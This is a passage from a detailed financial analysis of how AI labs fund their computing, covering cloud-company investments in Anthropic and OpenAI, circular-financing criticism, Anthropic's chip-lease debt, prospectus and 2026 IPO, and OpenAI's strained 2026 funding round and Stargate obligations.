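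Microsoft and Amazon then each invested in the other's partner. In November 2025 Microsoft promised to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic promised to buy $30 billion of Microsoft's computing. That month OpenAI also signed a $38 billion contract with Amazon, which did not invest in OpenAI at the time. In February 2026 Amazon announced that it would invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, $15 billion immediately and the rest if certain conditions were met. OpenAI added $100 billion to its contract and agreed to use Trainium, Amazon's own AI chip.

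| Investor and lab | Invested or promised | More, on conditions | Lab's spending commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13.75 billion by October 2024 | none announced | $250 billion, added in October 2025 |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $18 billion by June 2026 | $15 billion | at least $110 billion by April 2036 |
| Google and Anthropic | about $13.5 billion | $30 billion | at least $121.3 billion by July 2033 |
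| Microsoft and Anthropic | up to $5 billion | none announced | at least $44.9 billion by June 2033 |
| Amazon and OpenAI | $15 billion | $35 billion | $138 billion over about eight years |

*Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) summarizes the minimum spending commitments in Anthropic's prospectus. If Anthropic spends less than its minimum with Google or Amazon, it must pay the difference. It can leave the Amazon contract only if Amazon commits a serious breach and fails to fix it. It can also cancel any block of capacity that Microsoft has not delivered.

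### Why a cloud company might accept a lower return

A financial investor who puts $4 billion into a lab that fails loses $4 billion. The cloud company in the example would lose only $2.4 billion, because the lab spent the full $4 billion on the company's computing, which cost $2.4 billion to supply. The company would break even if its shares were worth $2.4 billion, so it could pay two thirds more for them than a financial investor would, which makes equity cheaper for the lab.

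This advantage depends on the cloud company having capacity it would not otherwise have sold. If another customer would have paid full price for the same chips, the investment costs the company the whole $4 billion. Computing was scarce when the cloud companies made their early deals. Microsoft and Amazon both told investors in 2024 that they had less AI capacity than customers wanted.

The internal documents that the FTC collected point to other motives. One cloud company saw its partnership as a "bridge" until its own models were competitive. Executives at another agreed that paying for both a partner's models and their own made no sense. Another motive was to keep a leading lab from training only on a competitor's chips, and one participant said joint design work had made the investor's chips better value. One company noted that it could resell the computing capacity or use it itself if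 its partner ran out of money.

A cloud company also knows things about a lab that most investors must take on trust. In Bolton and Scharfstein's theory, funding breaks down partly because investors cannot verify what a company earns. The FTC found that one cloud company received weekly revenue figures and customer counts from its partner. Cloud companies also run marketplaces where customers buy AI models. According to EconoTimes, these marketplaces together brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023. An investor that handles some of a lab's sales has less reason to fear false accounts, so it can keep funding the lab through a bad year with more confidence.

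Whether the cloud companies will keep funding a lab through a setback depends on the contract. Amazon's remaining $15 billion depends on Amazon's own progress in delivering computing, so a disappointing model would not by itself stop it. Google's $30 billion can depend on Anthropic's revenue, so it would be hardest to get when Anthropic most needed it. That makes it more like an ordinary funding round than like the patient capital Google gave DeepMind.

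Little evidence suggests that cloud companies accepted a lower return in 2026. In April Amazon bought the same class of Anthropic shares that other investors had bought in February at a $380 billion valuation. Five weeks later a new round valued Anthropic at $965 billion. If Amazon paid the February price, it got a bargain, probably because Anthropic needed its computing. Amazon could have given up some of that gain by discounting the computing, but Anthropic blacked out many of the commercial terms, including several of the prices at which notes convert into shares.

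### What the labs gave up

OpenAI's exclusive contract made its growth depend on how much computing capacity Microsoft planned to build. By October 2024, OpenAI's leaders were complaining that Microsoft was supplying servers too slowly, according to The Information. Switching to another cloud provider would also have been slow. OpenAI's public code suggests that it was still adapting its systems to Microsoft's cloud 17 months after the 2019 deal.

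Custom chips make switching cloud providers even harder. Trainium chips are available only through Amazon's cloud and need their own software, so a lab that builds its models around them must rewrite code if it changes supplier. In exchange, the lab gets engineering help and a say in the design of later chips. Amazon and Anthropic, for example, develop Trainium together.

Some contracts also restricted what a lab could do with its own models. At least one lab could not release a model through its own service before putting it on its partner's cloud, and could not keep a much better version for its direct customers. At least one cloud company had access to its partner's model outputs and planned to train its own models on them. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in 2023 that Microsoft had the rights, people and computing to continue the work alone if OpenAI disappeared.

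Anthropic kept more formal control. Its cloud investors mostly hold Class N shares, which have the same economic rights as ordinary shares but generally no votes, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The shares generally gain votes if their owner sells them to an unconnected buyer. Amazon is expected to hold 14.7% and Google 13.7% after the listing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). Rijo reports that Amazon's stake is capped at 12%, so the cap presumably excludes some of its holdings.

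Labs have regained some bargaining power by having several investors that compete with one another. The announcement of Anthropic's May 2026 funding round, published by Singapore's state investor GIC (2026), described Claude as the first frontier model on all three of the largest clouds. Amazon remained Anthropic's main provider, but Anthropic could place its next order for computing with another company. OpenAI had no such choice in 2019, when it had one backer and almost no revenue.

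Labs without a cloud partner had more trouble getting chips. One cloud company wrote internally in 2023 that it could not serve a growing number of startups that needed chips for short periods. Late that year, a developer told reporters that it was impossible to get AI servers without an existing contract or payment in advance. A partnership then gave a lab access to computing as well as money, while a young company with only cash might have had to wait months for either Google's or Amazon's chips.

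### What the FTC and the British regulator concluded

The FTC ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic to hand over documents in January 2024, and its staff published a study of the companies' partnerships a year later. The staff used the term "circular spending" for investing in a lab that must spend much of the money with the investor, and thought cloud companies might use this practice to limit their possible losses. They warned that the partnerships could make it harder for other developers to get computing and skilled staff, raise the cost of switching suppliers, and give cloud companies private information useful for building rival products.

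The study covered only three partnerships and did not assess whether anyone had broken the law. It is better evidence of what the contracts contained than of how they affected competition. Two of the five commissioners supported it only in part, according to the *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2025). Ferguson became chairman of the FTC three days later.

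Britain's Competition and Markets Authority asked the narrower question of whether the partnerships counted as mergers it could review. In September 2024 it decided that Amazon's partnership with Anthropic did not, because Anthropic's British sales and the companies' combined market share were too small. Two months later it found that Google had not gained material influence over Anthropic. Material influence is the lowest level of control that British merger law recognizes.

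Microsoft and OpenAI were a closer case. City AM's *CMA clears probe into Microsoft’s OpenAI investment* reports that the CMA found Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019 but had never gained de facto control, which would have created a new merger to review. The authority closed the case on 5 March 2025 (CMA, *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry*, 2023). Its executive director, Joel Bamford, warned that the decision was about jurisdiction and did not declare the partnership harmless, according to ITPro's *The CMA just dropped its probe into the Microsoft–OpenAI deal*.

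The law firm Macfarlanes points out that the partnership changed materially during the 15-month inquiry. Microsoft gave up its board observer and then its exclusivity, and Bamford said the CMA had taken recent changes into account. The open case may therefore have reduced Microsoft's influence over OpenAI more than the decision did, though OpenAI's shortage of computing gave both companies a reason to change the terms anyway.

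### The charge of circular financing

In circular financing, a supplier invests money in a customer, which spends it on the supplier's products. Worry about this spread in autumn 2025, after the chip maker Nvidia agreed to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI. By then, almost every article about a possible AI bust mentioned such deals, according to *Should we worry about AI's circular deals?* (Smith, 2025). Critics fear that the deals make demand for computing look larger than it is. If investors then lost faith in the labs, the cloud companies would lose sales at the same time as their stakes in the labs lost value.

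*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) argues that ordinary investors press a young company to keep its computing bill down, while a cloud company that invests in it earns more when the bill rises. It adds that a high bill makes the industry look hard to enter, which helps to justify a higher valuation in the next round. Grogan wrote in March 2026 that this structure was already collapsing, but within three months Anthropic's valuation had more than doubled. Anthropic's shortage of computing in the third quarter also doesn't suggest careless spending.

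Baker accepts that a company may properly invest in a promising customer, but argues that much of what Anthropic pays Amazon and Alphabet comes from them directly or indirectly. The indirect money comes from other investors who gained confidence because Amazon and Alphabet had invested. That influence is real but hard to measure. By this definition, almost any money a lab raises after a famous company invests could count as circular.

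In *The Hater's Guide To Circular Financing (Part Two)*, Zitron (2026), a much harsher critic, cites analysts' estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic provide more than 70% of the AI revenue at Amazon, Microsoft and Google. If they are right, the cloud companies depend dangerously on two customers, but the estimates do not show where those customers get their money.

The labs now get much of the money they spend on computing from people who use their models. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 exceeded its computing bill of nearly $10 billion by about $7 billion. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have invested about $36 billion in Anthropic since 2023, if Microsoft has paid in full, which would cover less than a year of computing at that rate. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's cash flow for the first half of 2026 at plus $3.9 billion. Most of Anthropic's new capital also came from other investors,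 since the cloud companies supplied only $15 billion of the $65 billion it raised in May.

The charge fits 2023 much better, when Amazon's investment and Anthropic's promised spending were equal and Anthropic had little revenue. It may fit again if growth stops. Anthropic owes its suppliers a total of about $70 billion over the 12 months from September 2026, slightly more than a year of revenue at the third-quarter rate.

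### What evidence would settle it

Money is interchangeable, so nobody can trace a particular dollar from Amazon's investment to Amazon's sales. A more useful test is whether the lab could pay for its computing using only what its customers pay it. Anthropic passed this test in the third quarter, although its other expenses left it with a small operating loss. OpenAI is harder to judge because AllMind found no public accounts from it as of September 2026, though Epoch AI estimates that its revenue has grown about as fast as its spending on computing.

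PitchBook (2026) describes Amazon and Google as both Anthropic's largest investors and its largest revenue counterparties, and warns that a retreat by either would hurt Anthropic's sales and funding at once. Whether this revenue is circular depends on the final customer. If a bank buys Claude through Amazon's marketplace, the demand comes from outside the two companies, even though Amazon handles the payment. If Amazon buys Claude for its own products, or pays for it with credits given to startups, some of the money is still circulating between Amazon and Anthropic. A breakdown of marketplace revenue by final customer would separate these cases.

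Labs also buy computing from suppliers that own no stake in them. Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for chips that Elon Musk's companies had installed for their own AI work. Anthropic got no investment in return, so it presumably wanted the computing itself. OpenAI also agreed to buy an extra $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services without new money from Microsoft, but it needed Microsoft's consent to its restructuring and may have offered the contract to get it.

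Outsiders can apply these tests only in part. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) collected more than 13,000 public documents on links between AI companies for *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, but cautioned that private deals were missing. The newsletter capefearadvisors found a reported $6.8 billion contract between Anthropic and the cloud company CoreWeave in a press release, but in none of CoreWeave's securities filings (*Anthropic, Adding It Up*). The prices that labs pay their investors are also mostly secret, so outsiders can't tell how much of its AI revenue a cloud company won by offering labs discounts or investing in them.

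## Anthropic: leased chips, suppliers' guarantees and a stock market listing

Suppliers other than cloud companies also help Anthropic pay for its computing. In June 2026 investment funds and banks agreed to lend $34.5 billion for Google TPU chips that Anthropic leases. Other lenders have put $15.2 billion into five data center projects that will house its equipment. Anthropic borrowed none of this money. Google and Broadcom, which produces the chips with Google, promised to cover part of the lenders' losses if the rent payments stop. In November Anthropic sold shares to the public, and the documents it had to publish first show how much it has promised to spend.

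### The chip lease

The borrower, a special purpose vehicle called AI XPV Platform, uses the loans to buy racks (cabinets of chips ready to install) and leases them to Anthropic for five years. The racks will draw more than one gigawatt of power. Anthropic's rent covers the interest and principal, which would come to about $8 billion a year if paid in equal installments. The racks are collateral in case the rent stops.

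Apollo (2026), an investment firm that manages about $1 trillion, announced the deal on 9 June and called it the largest private financing ever. Its funds led the lending, alongside the investment firm Blackstone and several global banks. Broadcom first arranged to supply the racks to Anthropic under its own contracts. According to Broadcom's *Form 10-Q* (2026), an "investor partner" then took over agreements to buy the racks and lease them to a customer. Broadcom had $19.6 billion in cash at the time, so it would have had to borrow heavily to own the racks itself.

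The lenders pay in stages. Epoch AI expects about 16 payments over a little more than a year as the racks arrive, with around $24 billion paid out by summer 2027. This keeps the debt roughly in line with the equipment that secures it. But lenders must hold money ready without earning the full interest on it, and some investors turned the deal down for that reason, according to The Paypers' *Apollo and Blackstone close USD 35 billion chip financing deal for Anthropic*, which draws on the Financial Times.

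The debt comes in three classes.

| Class | Amount | Interest rate | Broadcom's guarantee | Repaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 point above US Treasuries | yes | before B |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | yes | before B |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | no | last |

Banks bought the A1 notes, and investors who specialize in debt secured on assets bought A2. Buyers of the B notes paid 98 or 99 cents for each dollar of debt, depending on how much they took. None of the lenders got an early look at the accounts Anthropic was preparing for its listing. This mattered less to holders of the senior A1 and A2 notes, because they could rely on Broadcom.

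### What Broadcom owes after a default

Broadcom's backstop covers Anthropic's obligations under the lease. It grows as racks arrive, shrinks as Anthropic pays rent, and is capped at $29 billion. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks. The sale proceeds go to the senior lenders first, and Broadcom pays them any remaining shortfall, up to its limit.

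Suppose Anthropic stops paying when the vehicle owes $20 billion to senior lenders and $4 billion to junior ones, and the racks sell for $12 billion. The senior lenders receive all of that, Broadcom pays them another $8 billion, and the junior lenders lose everything. The racks would have to sell for more than $20 billion before the junior lenders got anything.

A sale of the chips would probably come at a bad time. Anthropic is most likely to default if demand for AI has fallen or a rival has taken its customers, and if demand has fallen, used AI chips would be cheap. TPUs also need software written for them, which limits the number of buyers. Broadcom would then be paying on its guarantee while its own chip sales were falling. Its operations generated $10.5 billion of cash in the quarter to early May, so the maximum payment equals nearly nine months of cash at that rate. Broadcom could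 survive that, but it would struggle to guarantee many such deals at once.

### What the guarantee is worth

The A2 lenders accept 2.75 percentage points less than the B lenders. On $24 billion, that is

$24 billion × 0.0275 = $660 million a year

once the vehicle has drawn the whole amount, and less as Anthropic repays it. Epoch AI treats the gap as an upper bound on the value of the guarantee, because A2 has two advantages over B. Broadcom stands behind it, and it is first in line for the proceeds of a sale. Lenders would have charged less for senior debt than for junior debt even if Broadcom had promised nothing, so the guarantee accounts for only part of the $660 million.

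The guarantee could also be worth more than this calculation suggests, for two reasons. First, the B lenders' discount adds roughly half a point a year to their return, which would raise the ceiling to about $780 million. Second, the calculation assumes that someone would have lent $24 billion without a guarantee. Lenders did accept $4.5 billion of B notes relying on Anthropic's rent and the racks, so some would trust a lab directly, but nobody knows how much more they would have lent at 8.5% or any other interest rate. If they would not have lent much more, the guarantee's main value to Anthropic was access to the chips.

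Even $780 million a year is small compared with a computing bill of nearly $10 billion a quarter, so access to the other $30 billion probably mattered more to Anthropic than the lower rate.

### Rent paid with notes

Broadcom also lends to Anthropic directly. Among the contracts published with the prospectus, Rijo found an agreement that took effect on 31 March 2026. Under it, Broadcom will accept up to $42 billion of notes instead of cash for the chip rent that an Anthropic subsidiary owes under a separate equipment lease. Anthropic can't use the notes for anything else.

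The notes carry 9% interest, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during what the contract calls a breach period. Broadcom adds the interest to the debt every quarter instead of collecting it in cash, so $1 billion of rent deferred for five years would grow to $1.56 billion at 9% and $1.90 billion at 13%. Both rates are higher than the 8.5% on the junior chip debt, which is secured by racks. But the notes let Anthropic keep its chips in a quarter when cash is short, an option that a lease from outside investors does not provide and that a lab with a rich parent gets for free.

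If the two arrangements don't overlap, Broadcom could eventually have $29 billion at risk through its guarantee and $42 billion through the notes. Together, that is more cash than its operations would generate in a year and a half at the spring's rate. Its willingness to take this risk depends on its profit on the chips. In the quarter to May, Broadcom kept 69 cents of each dollar of sales after the cost of supplying its products. A supplier with margins like that can afford to lose part of a loan that wins a large order.

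### Data centers that rely on Google's promise

Anthropic turned to Fluidstack, a cloud company that builds and operates computing clusters, for buildings with the power and cooling the chips need. Fluidstack rents space at five sites from their developers and supplies it to Anthropic. Each project has its own company, which borrows the money for construction, owns the building and collects the rent.

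| Project | Developer | Capacity | Debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lake Mariner | TeraWulf | 378 MW | $3.2 billion |
| Barber Lake | Cipher | 207 MW | $1.7 billion |
| Abernathy | Fluidstack joint venture | 168 MW | $1.3 billion |
| River Bend | Hut 8 | 245 MW | $3.3 billion |
| Meridian Arc | Next Frontier and Fluidstack | 430 MW | $5.7 billion |

Epoch AI, which compiled these figures, puts the total at 1.43 gigawatts and about $15.2 billion of debt. That is $10.6 million per megawatt for the buildings, compared with up to $34.5 million for the chips. The split is close to the rule of thumb that equipment makes up three quarters of a data center's cost. Working with several developers also let Anthropic use sites that already had large power connections, which take longer to obtain than loans.

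TeraWulf, the developer of Lake Mariner in Barker, New York, became known for mining bitcoin. In October 2025 its subsidiary sold $3.2 billion of 7.75% notes due in 2030, according to *TeraWulf subsidiary prices $3.2 billion offering of senior notes* (2025). Fluidstack had agreed to pay $6.7 billion of rent over ten years, or $16 billion if it uses two five-year extensions, according to *TeraWulf to Expand AI Hosting Agreements with Fluidstack* by Paul, Weiss, the law firm that advised TeraWulf. Google guaranteed $3.2 billion of Fluidstack's obligations. In return, TeraWulf gave Google warrants, which are rights to buy shares at a set price, equal to about 14% of the company.

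Bloomberg's *‘Google Backstop’ Adds New Twist to Data Center Financing Frenzy* (2025) reports that investors placed more than $10 billion of orders for the notes, over three times the amount offered. Rating agencies graded the notes Ba2 and BB, in the upper part of the junk range, despite Google's support.

One likely reason is that Google's support begins only when the lease does. TeraWulf's filings show that if Fluidstack misses a payment or becomes insolvent after the lease starts, Google can either pay a termination fee or step in and keep the lease going. But Fluidstack may cancel if construction runs late enough, and TeraWulf warns in the risk factors collected in Quiver Quantitative's *Risk Factors Dashboard* that this would not trigger the guarantee. Until the buildings are ready, lenders depend on TeraWulf's own promise to finish them.

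The notes also fall due long before the lease ends. Interest uses up about $250 million a year of an average rent of $670 million. Even with no other costs, four years of rent would repay only about half of the principal, so TeraWulf will have to borrow again around 2030, when lenders will know much better what an AI data center is worth. Similar notes for Abernathy, in Texas, were sold two months later at 7.25%, according to Paul, Weiss' *TeraWulf Joint Venture Completes $1.3 Billion Senior Secured Notes Offering* (2025). Both rates are well above the 5.75% on the guaranteed chip debt, although the buildings should outlast the chips. The data center lenders provided money before the buildings existed, while the chip lenders release it only when a rack arrives.

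### What the prospectus showed

Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October 2026 and amended it several times in November. Revenue for the first half of the year was $16.3 billion, 14 times as much as a year earlier. The company had an operating loss of $693 million for the half but an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter.

The net loss was $80.7 billion, nearly all of it on paper. *AI*, a newsletter post about the filing (Parekh, 2026), attributes $72.4 billion of the loss to convertible notes and similar instruments. If an investor lent Anthropic $1 billion on notes that convert into shares now worth $5 billion, accounting rules make Anthropic record the extra $4 billion as a loss. The rise in Anthropic's value that produced Amazon's gains on its investment therefore increased Anthropic's reported loss, though no money left the company. A further $8.8 billion of the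 loss came from similar revaluations of agreements to sell notes.

Anthropic's operations brought in $3.9 billion in cash in the half, and capital spending took only $482 million of it (Tully, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*). Alphabet's capital spending averaged more than $482 million a day in the third quarter, because Alphabet buys the kind of equipment that Anthropic leases.

According to Parekh, Anthropic had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. Tully gives $122 billion, but the higher figure agrees with Mowshowitz's count.

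Anthropic's revenue per dollar of computing rose from about 40 cents in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. It then fell to about $1.70 in the third quarter, when the company rented $5.0 billion of computing at short notice. Revenue still grew 47% from the previous quarter, but Rijo reports an operating loss of $567 million. That loss includes a non-cash charge of $2.0 billion for matching employees' donations. Without the charge, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

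### How much Anthropic has promised to pay

Published totals for Anthropic's commitments run from $475 billion to $901 billion. The October filing left the total blank, so journalists added up the contracts themselves and did not all count the same ones. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) gives one total for cloud contracts and another that includes chip leases. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gives a figure between the two. Anthropic supplied its own total in November, and *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (EconoTimes, 2026) covers the latest version.

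| Total | Source | Filing | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| $475 billion | Kahn | 26 October | cloud computing only, at least |
| $567 billion | Forlini | 26 October | computing, at most |
| $630 billion | Tully | 26 October | seven cloud contracts and equipment leases |
| $750 billion | Kahn | 26 October | cloud computing and chip leases, at most |
| about $800 billion | Parekh | 26 October | commitments added up by partner |
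| $895.4 billion | Rijo | 2 November | all purchase commitments and leases, including those signed after September |
| $900.9 billion | EconoTimes | 10 November | purchase and lease obligations, updated |

Most of the gap comes from different definitions. Parekh lists $161 billion of five-year TPU leases through Broadcom, and adding these to Kahn's cloud total gives $636 billion, close to Tully's figure. Forlini's number matches neither definition and probably leaves out some leases. The later date explains part of the rest, since Google's cloud contract alone grew by $6.8 billion between the first filing and the second.

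Tully calculated that Anthropic could not cancel $441 billion, or 70%, of the $630 billion. The fuller November total allows a better estimate. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) reports that $213.8 billion of it depends on conditions or comes with termination rights. The other $681.6 billion, about 76%, is firm. Sean notes that Anthropic pays the cloud companies only as they deliver capacity, so even firm commitments depend on the suppliers' performance.

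The payments stretch to 2045. About $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 2026, and a total of $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. From October 2027 to the end of 2030, Anthropic therefore owes an average of $117 billion a year, about 1.7 times its annual revenue at the third-quarter rate. Its revenue has grown far faster than would be needed to cover these payments, but Anthropic will also have to pay salaries and order more computing.

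### The listing

Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each, above its proposed range of $70 to $78, and they began trading on 19 November. At that price, the company was worth about $1.5 trillion. Tully had reported expectations of $1.8 trillion to $2.0 trillion a few weeks earlier, though by late October some investors were discussing $1.5 trillion to $1.7 trillion. Anthropic was worth $2.01 trillion in the first trades and about $1.75 trillion at the end of the day, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026).

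Anthropic raised $81 billion from its initial sale of 980 million shares. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026) reports that further sales at the same price brought the public offering to 1.127 billion shares and $93.5 billion. Seven companies, including Broadcom, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought another $26 billion of shares privately, bringing the total to $119.5 billion before expenses. Suppliers therefore provided more than a fifth of the money, and Anthropic will spend some of it on their chips and computing.

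Anthropic's initial public offering was the largest on record by money raised. It raised $81 billion, excluding the private placement, which was not part of the public offering. SpaceX had raised about $75 billion in June, and the next largest offering, by the chip maker SK Hynix, raised $26.5 billion. SpaceX's offering was the largest by market value, with the company worth $2.1 trillion at the end of its first day of trading.

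The existing owners gave up about 8% of the company for $119.5 billion. At February's valuation of $380 billion, they would have given up about 24% for the same sum. The shares traded at roughly $82 in late November and above $110 a week later, so the stake that owners give up in Anthropic's next share sale may depend heavily on the week the company chooses.

### Is financing the limit?

Epoch AI concludes that financing will not soon limit frontier computing. It cites the nearly $50 billion of debt behind the building plan that Anthropic announced in November 2025, and reasons that larger labs should be able to finance larger projects. The listing, three months after the study, supports this conclusion. Anthropic also ran short of computing in the third quarter despite having ample cash, which supports it too.

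The dates weaken the argument that lenders trusted Anthropic before its success. Broadcom and Apollo date the chip financing, which is 69% of the debt, to June 2026, although Epoch AI places much of the lending early that year. By June, Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed $47 billion and it had just raised $65 billion from shareholders. The buyers of the Lake Mariner notes did lend early, a month before Anthropic announced its plan, but they were relying on TeraWulf, Fluidstack and Google. Broadcom took a risk on Anthropic before the chip lenders did, when it agreed in March to accept notes as rent.

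It is also unclear how much more debt suppliers can guarantee. Apollo and Broadcom want the platform to finance more than 20 gigawatts by 2028, which would take nearly $700 billion at the first deal's cost per gigawatt. If Broadcom guaranteed the same share of the debt as in that deal, it would be liable for about $600 billion, or some 14 times its annual operating cash flow. Repayments would reduce the exposure over time, but not fast enough. Either other companies will have to share the guarantees, or lenders will have to accept much more debt like the B notes. Epoch AI expects lenders to become willing to do so after a record of punctual payments.

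That record depends on customers who have committed to little future spending. Kahn reports that about 80% of first-half revenue came from businesses that pay by usage, many of which can cut back or leave with little or no notice. At the end of June, customers had contracted for about $10.8 billion of future purchases, less than a sixth of what Anthropic owes its suppliers in the year from September. So far, existing customers have increased their spending to about nine times the level of a year earlier, and Anthropic offers discounts to those who sign multi-year contracts. Dario Amodei said in December 2025 that the company plans around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of what it expects, so that it can still pay if demand falls short.

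By a rough calculation, if revenue stays at the third-quarter rate of $68 billion a year, costs other than computing stay at about $22 billion, and Anthropic orders nothing new, it would use up about $257 billion by the end of 2030. That is slightly more than its June cash and the proceeds of the listing combined. If revenue fell by half, the money would run out in 2029. The money might last longer, because Anthropic could delay some rent with Broadcom's notes, drop some conditional contracts or resell capacity.

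This should reassure lenders, since the five-year chip lease would be mostly paid off by then. But a lab that ordered no new computing for four years would not stay at the frontier. Financing does not limit Anthropic while its sales are growing. If sales stopped growing, it would owe the most when lenders and shareholders were least willing to supply more money, and its existing commitments would make it hard to cut spending.

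## OpenAI: private share sales and data centers built on other companies' debt

OpenAI, like Anthropic, has promised its suppliers hundreds of billions of dollars and owns few of the data centers it uses. Its shares don't trade on an exchange, so it sells them privately at a negotiated price. Much of its computing depends on loans to the cloud company Oracle and to Oracle's landlords. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI struggled to sell as many shares as it wanted, and the cost of insuring Oracle's debt rose to a record.

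### From a $122 billion round to an unfinished one

OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026), published on 27 February, announced $110 billion of new investment. Amazon promised $50 billion, and Nvidia and the Japanese investment group SoftBank promised $30 billion each. They valued OpenAI at $730 billion before the new money. Other investors joined in March and brought the total to $122 billion, which bought about 14% of the company.

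OpenAI went back to investors in September.

| Date in 2026 | Amount | Valuation |
|---|---|---|
| March | $122 billion promised | $730 billion before the new money |
| September | about $30 billion sought | more than $1.4 trillion |
| Late October | about $20 billion sought | $1.25 trillion |
| 6 November | $11 billion received | $1.25 trillion |
| Early December | up to $9 billion still to come | $1.25 trillion |

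*OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back* (Dina, 2026) reports that OpenAI lowered the valuation for its funding round and, a week later, cut the target from $30 billion to $20 billion after some investors reduced their commitments. By its 30 October deadline, OpenAI had raised less than half of the original target. Investors from the United Arab Emirates, including the state-backed fund MGX, were likely to be the largest backers, and their deal would also give OpenAI an option to lease computing capacity in the region. *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the first $11 billion arrived a week after the deadline.

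Despite the shortfall, OpenAI might have been able to raise the full $30 billion at a price closer to that of the March round. The new price was still 47% above the $852 billion that OpenAI was worth after that round. At the March price, raising $30 billion would have required existing owners to give up only about 3.4% of the company. But a lower price reduces the value of employees' shares, forces Amazon and other investors to mark down their stakes, and makes the shares weaker security for loans. Economists would call this capital rationing only if investors had refused to invest at any price OpenAI could accept, and OpenAI doesn't seem to have tested that.

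### What investors objected to

Investors complained to the Financial Times that OpenAI's finances were opaque and that it was spending cash too quickly, according to *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* (Landymore, 2026). An adviser to wealthy individuals said none of their clients wanted to take part.

The complaint about opacity arose from a revision to the annualized revenue figure that OpenAI gives investors. The figure adds current subscriptions to a projection of recent usage. In September OpenAI told investors to expect about $50 billion, nearly $20 billion less than it had told them a month before. AI shares fell when the revision became public on 8 October, as Wheatley reported in *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower* (2026). Deutscher calls the lower figure "net" revenue, so some of the gap may come from a change in what OpenAI counted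 rather than from missing sales. Outsiders can't check this because OpenAI doesn't publish accounts.

OpenAI's revenue growth rate is also uncertain. Deutscher reports that the $50 billion was 77% more than a year earlier, which implies about $28 billion in autumn 2025. In an estimate for Epoch AI, You and Bye found that revenue had tripled to over $40 billion, which implies about half that $28 billion a year earlier. The two growth figures can't both describe the same measure.

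Growth then stopped, at least for a while, and annualized revenue was still about $50 billion at the end of November. That was nearly 20% below OpenAI's internal target for the quarter, according to a Wall Street Journal report covered by The News International's *OpenAI unveils l fourth-quarter internal revenue targets* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Trails Its Own Q4 Revenue Target by 20% as GPT-6.2 Stumbles*, adds that consumers and businesses spent less than OpenAI expected in October and November. The Journal's sources blamed a weak reception for GPT-6.2, but OpenAI released that model in November, so it can't explain the shortfall in October.

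Something similar had happened in April, when the Journal reported that OpenAI had missed several monthly sales targets and that ChatGPT had fallen short of a goal of one billion weekly users by the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026). OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, had reportedly told colleagues that the company might be unable to pay for future computing contracts if revenue grew too slowly. OpenAI called the story "prime clickbait", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI called the growth report clickbait*. The technology analyst Gene Munster believed the story but thought investors were reading too much into it, as Roytburg reported in *OpenAI’s bad week misses the point, says tech analyst Gene Munster* (2026).

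Both the Journal and Munster were partly right. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, acknowledged in November that growth had slowed in the first half of the year, and said it had picked up after the company released GPT-5.6 Sol in June. The two flat months in the autumn may also be temporary. But OpenAI has to fund much larger commitments than it did in the spring of 2025, so each pause in growth is more expensive.

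OpenAI made an operating loss of $13.5 billion in its latest reported quarter, which according to the Financial Times is more than Anthropic's total operating losses to date. At an annual rate of $50 billion, OpenAI's revenue for the quarter was at most about $12.5 billion, so its costs were more than twice its revenue. Anthropic's costs exceeded its third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion by $567 million. Some of OpenAI's loss may be non-cash expenses, such as shares given to employees.

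The wider market also fell. On 30 October the Nasdaq index was 7.8% below the record it had set earlier that month, and investors feared tighter regulation after the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections. But Anthropic raised $81 billion by going public in the same market three weeks later, so falling markets explain only part of OpenAI's trouble. The two labs appeal to many of the same investors, so OpenAI wanted to finish its round before Anthropic's listing, but it didn't. An investor in both companies told the Financial Times that OpenAI was the biggest loser from Anthropic's IPO.

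OpenAI has put off its own listing until 2027. Publishing a prospectus would address the complaint about opacity, but it would also show the company's losses, which new shareholders would have to accept.

### How Stargate's bills reach Oracle

In January 2025 OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and MGX announced Stargate, a plan to invest $500 billion in American data centers over four years. In practice Stargate is a name for many separate projects, each with its own owners and lenders.

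Oracle has the largest part. It agreed to supply OpenAI with $300 billion of computing over five years, according to Kaohoon International's *Tech Stocks Rattle on Report of OpenAI Missing Key Revenue*. That averages $60 billion a year, more than OpenAI's current annualized revenue, though payments should start low and rise as Oracle delivers capacity.

At Stargate's first site, in Abilene, Texas, the developer Crusoe and two investment firms own the buildings. Four sets of companies share the financing, and each depends on the one below it in the table.

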